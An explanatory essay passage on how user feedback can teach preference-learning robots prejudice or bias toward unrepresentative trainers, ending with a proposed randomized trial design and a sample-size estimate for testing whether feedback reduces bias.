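Feedback can also make a fair robot unfair. In Hundt and colleagues' experiment, the prejudice began with the instruction to pack "the criminal block". A robot that follows its user's wishes more faithfully would carry out such an instruction more reliably. Hundt and colleagues suggest that a robot given this instruction should perhaps stop and refuse, which would mean overruling the user.

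Whether user feedback reduces bias depends on whom the bias harms. Users have a reason to correct a robot that misjudges them, and they know the right answer. But if a user is prejudiced against someone else, their corrections teach the robot the same prejudice. Suppose a homeowner praises a household robot whenever it follows a cleaner from one ethnic group around the house, and stops it from following anyone else. The robot learns what its user wants and does well by the usual measures of personalisation, but the cleaner has no way to correct it.

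Users can pass on prejudice through answers that seem harmless. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people chose one of six robots for each of four workplaces, including a hospital and a construction site. The robots differed only in colour. About half of the choices were silver or teal. When people picked a robot with a human skin tone, their choices tended to follow stereotypes, such as linking Latinos with manual labour and white people with professional jobs. Robots learn preferences from the same kind of choice, though the people in this experiment weren't teaching one.

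Unprejudiced teachers can still bias a robot if they are too few or too similar. Suppose 40 per cent of a robot's future users want it to move slowly, but only two of the 20 people who train it do. A robot that learns one speed for everyone will move fast, which suits only 60 per cent of its users. Another thousand answers from the same 20 people would increase its confidence in that speed but would not correct the bias. Participants in robot studies are often people universities can easily recruit, such as students. In Collier and colleagues' study, 58 per cent were aged 18 to 24, so a company that used the participants' average α as the factory setting for an assistive arm would be fitting it mostly to young adults.

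Including the right people isn't enough if the software draws the wrong conclusion from their answers, as with Banerjee and colleagues' simulated feeding arm, which asked fewer questions to spare disabled users effort.

### A trial that would test the claim about bias

An experiment on whether feedback reduces bias would start with a robot that treats two groups differently, such as the guide robot that ignores more requests from wheelchair users. Researchers would randomly assign robots to four conditions:

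- The robot gets no feedback.
- The robot tries out alternatives by itself and learns from the results.
- Users correct the robot and can see what it has concluded about them.
- A reviewer compares the robot's treatment of different groups and corrects it.

The second condition is needed because a robot may discover its mistakes without anyone's help. If robots in this condition did as well as those in the last two, researchers couldn't attribute a reduction in bias specifically to human feedback. The main measure would be the gap between the groups, because the average number of mistakes can fall while the gap stays the same. Researchers would also have to record how the robots treated visitors and staff who couldn't give feedback, and recruit some teachers from outside the group the robot already served well.

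The trial would have to be large. Suppose feedback cuts the share of requests that are wrongly ignored from 20 to 10 per cent for wheelchair users and from 10 to 5 per cent for everyone else, halving the gap between them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,200 requests from each group in each condition, or about 4,900 in total for two conditions. They would in fact need more, because requests from the same person tend to be similar. A laboratory study of ten people can show how users feel about a robot, but the data on whether it treats them fairly would have to come from a hospital or a fleet of home robots.
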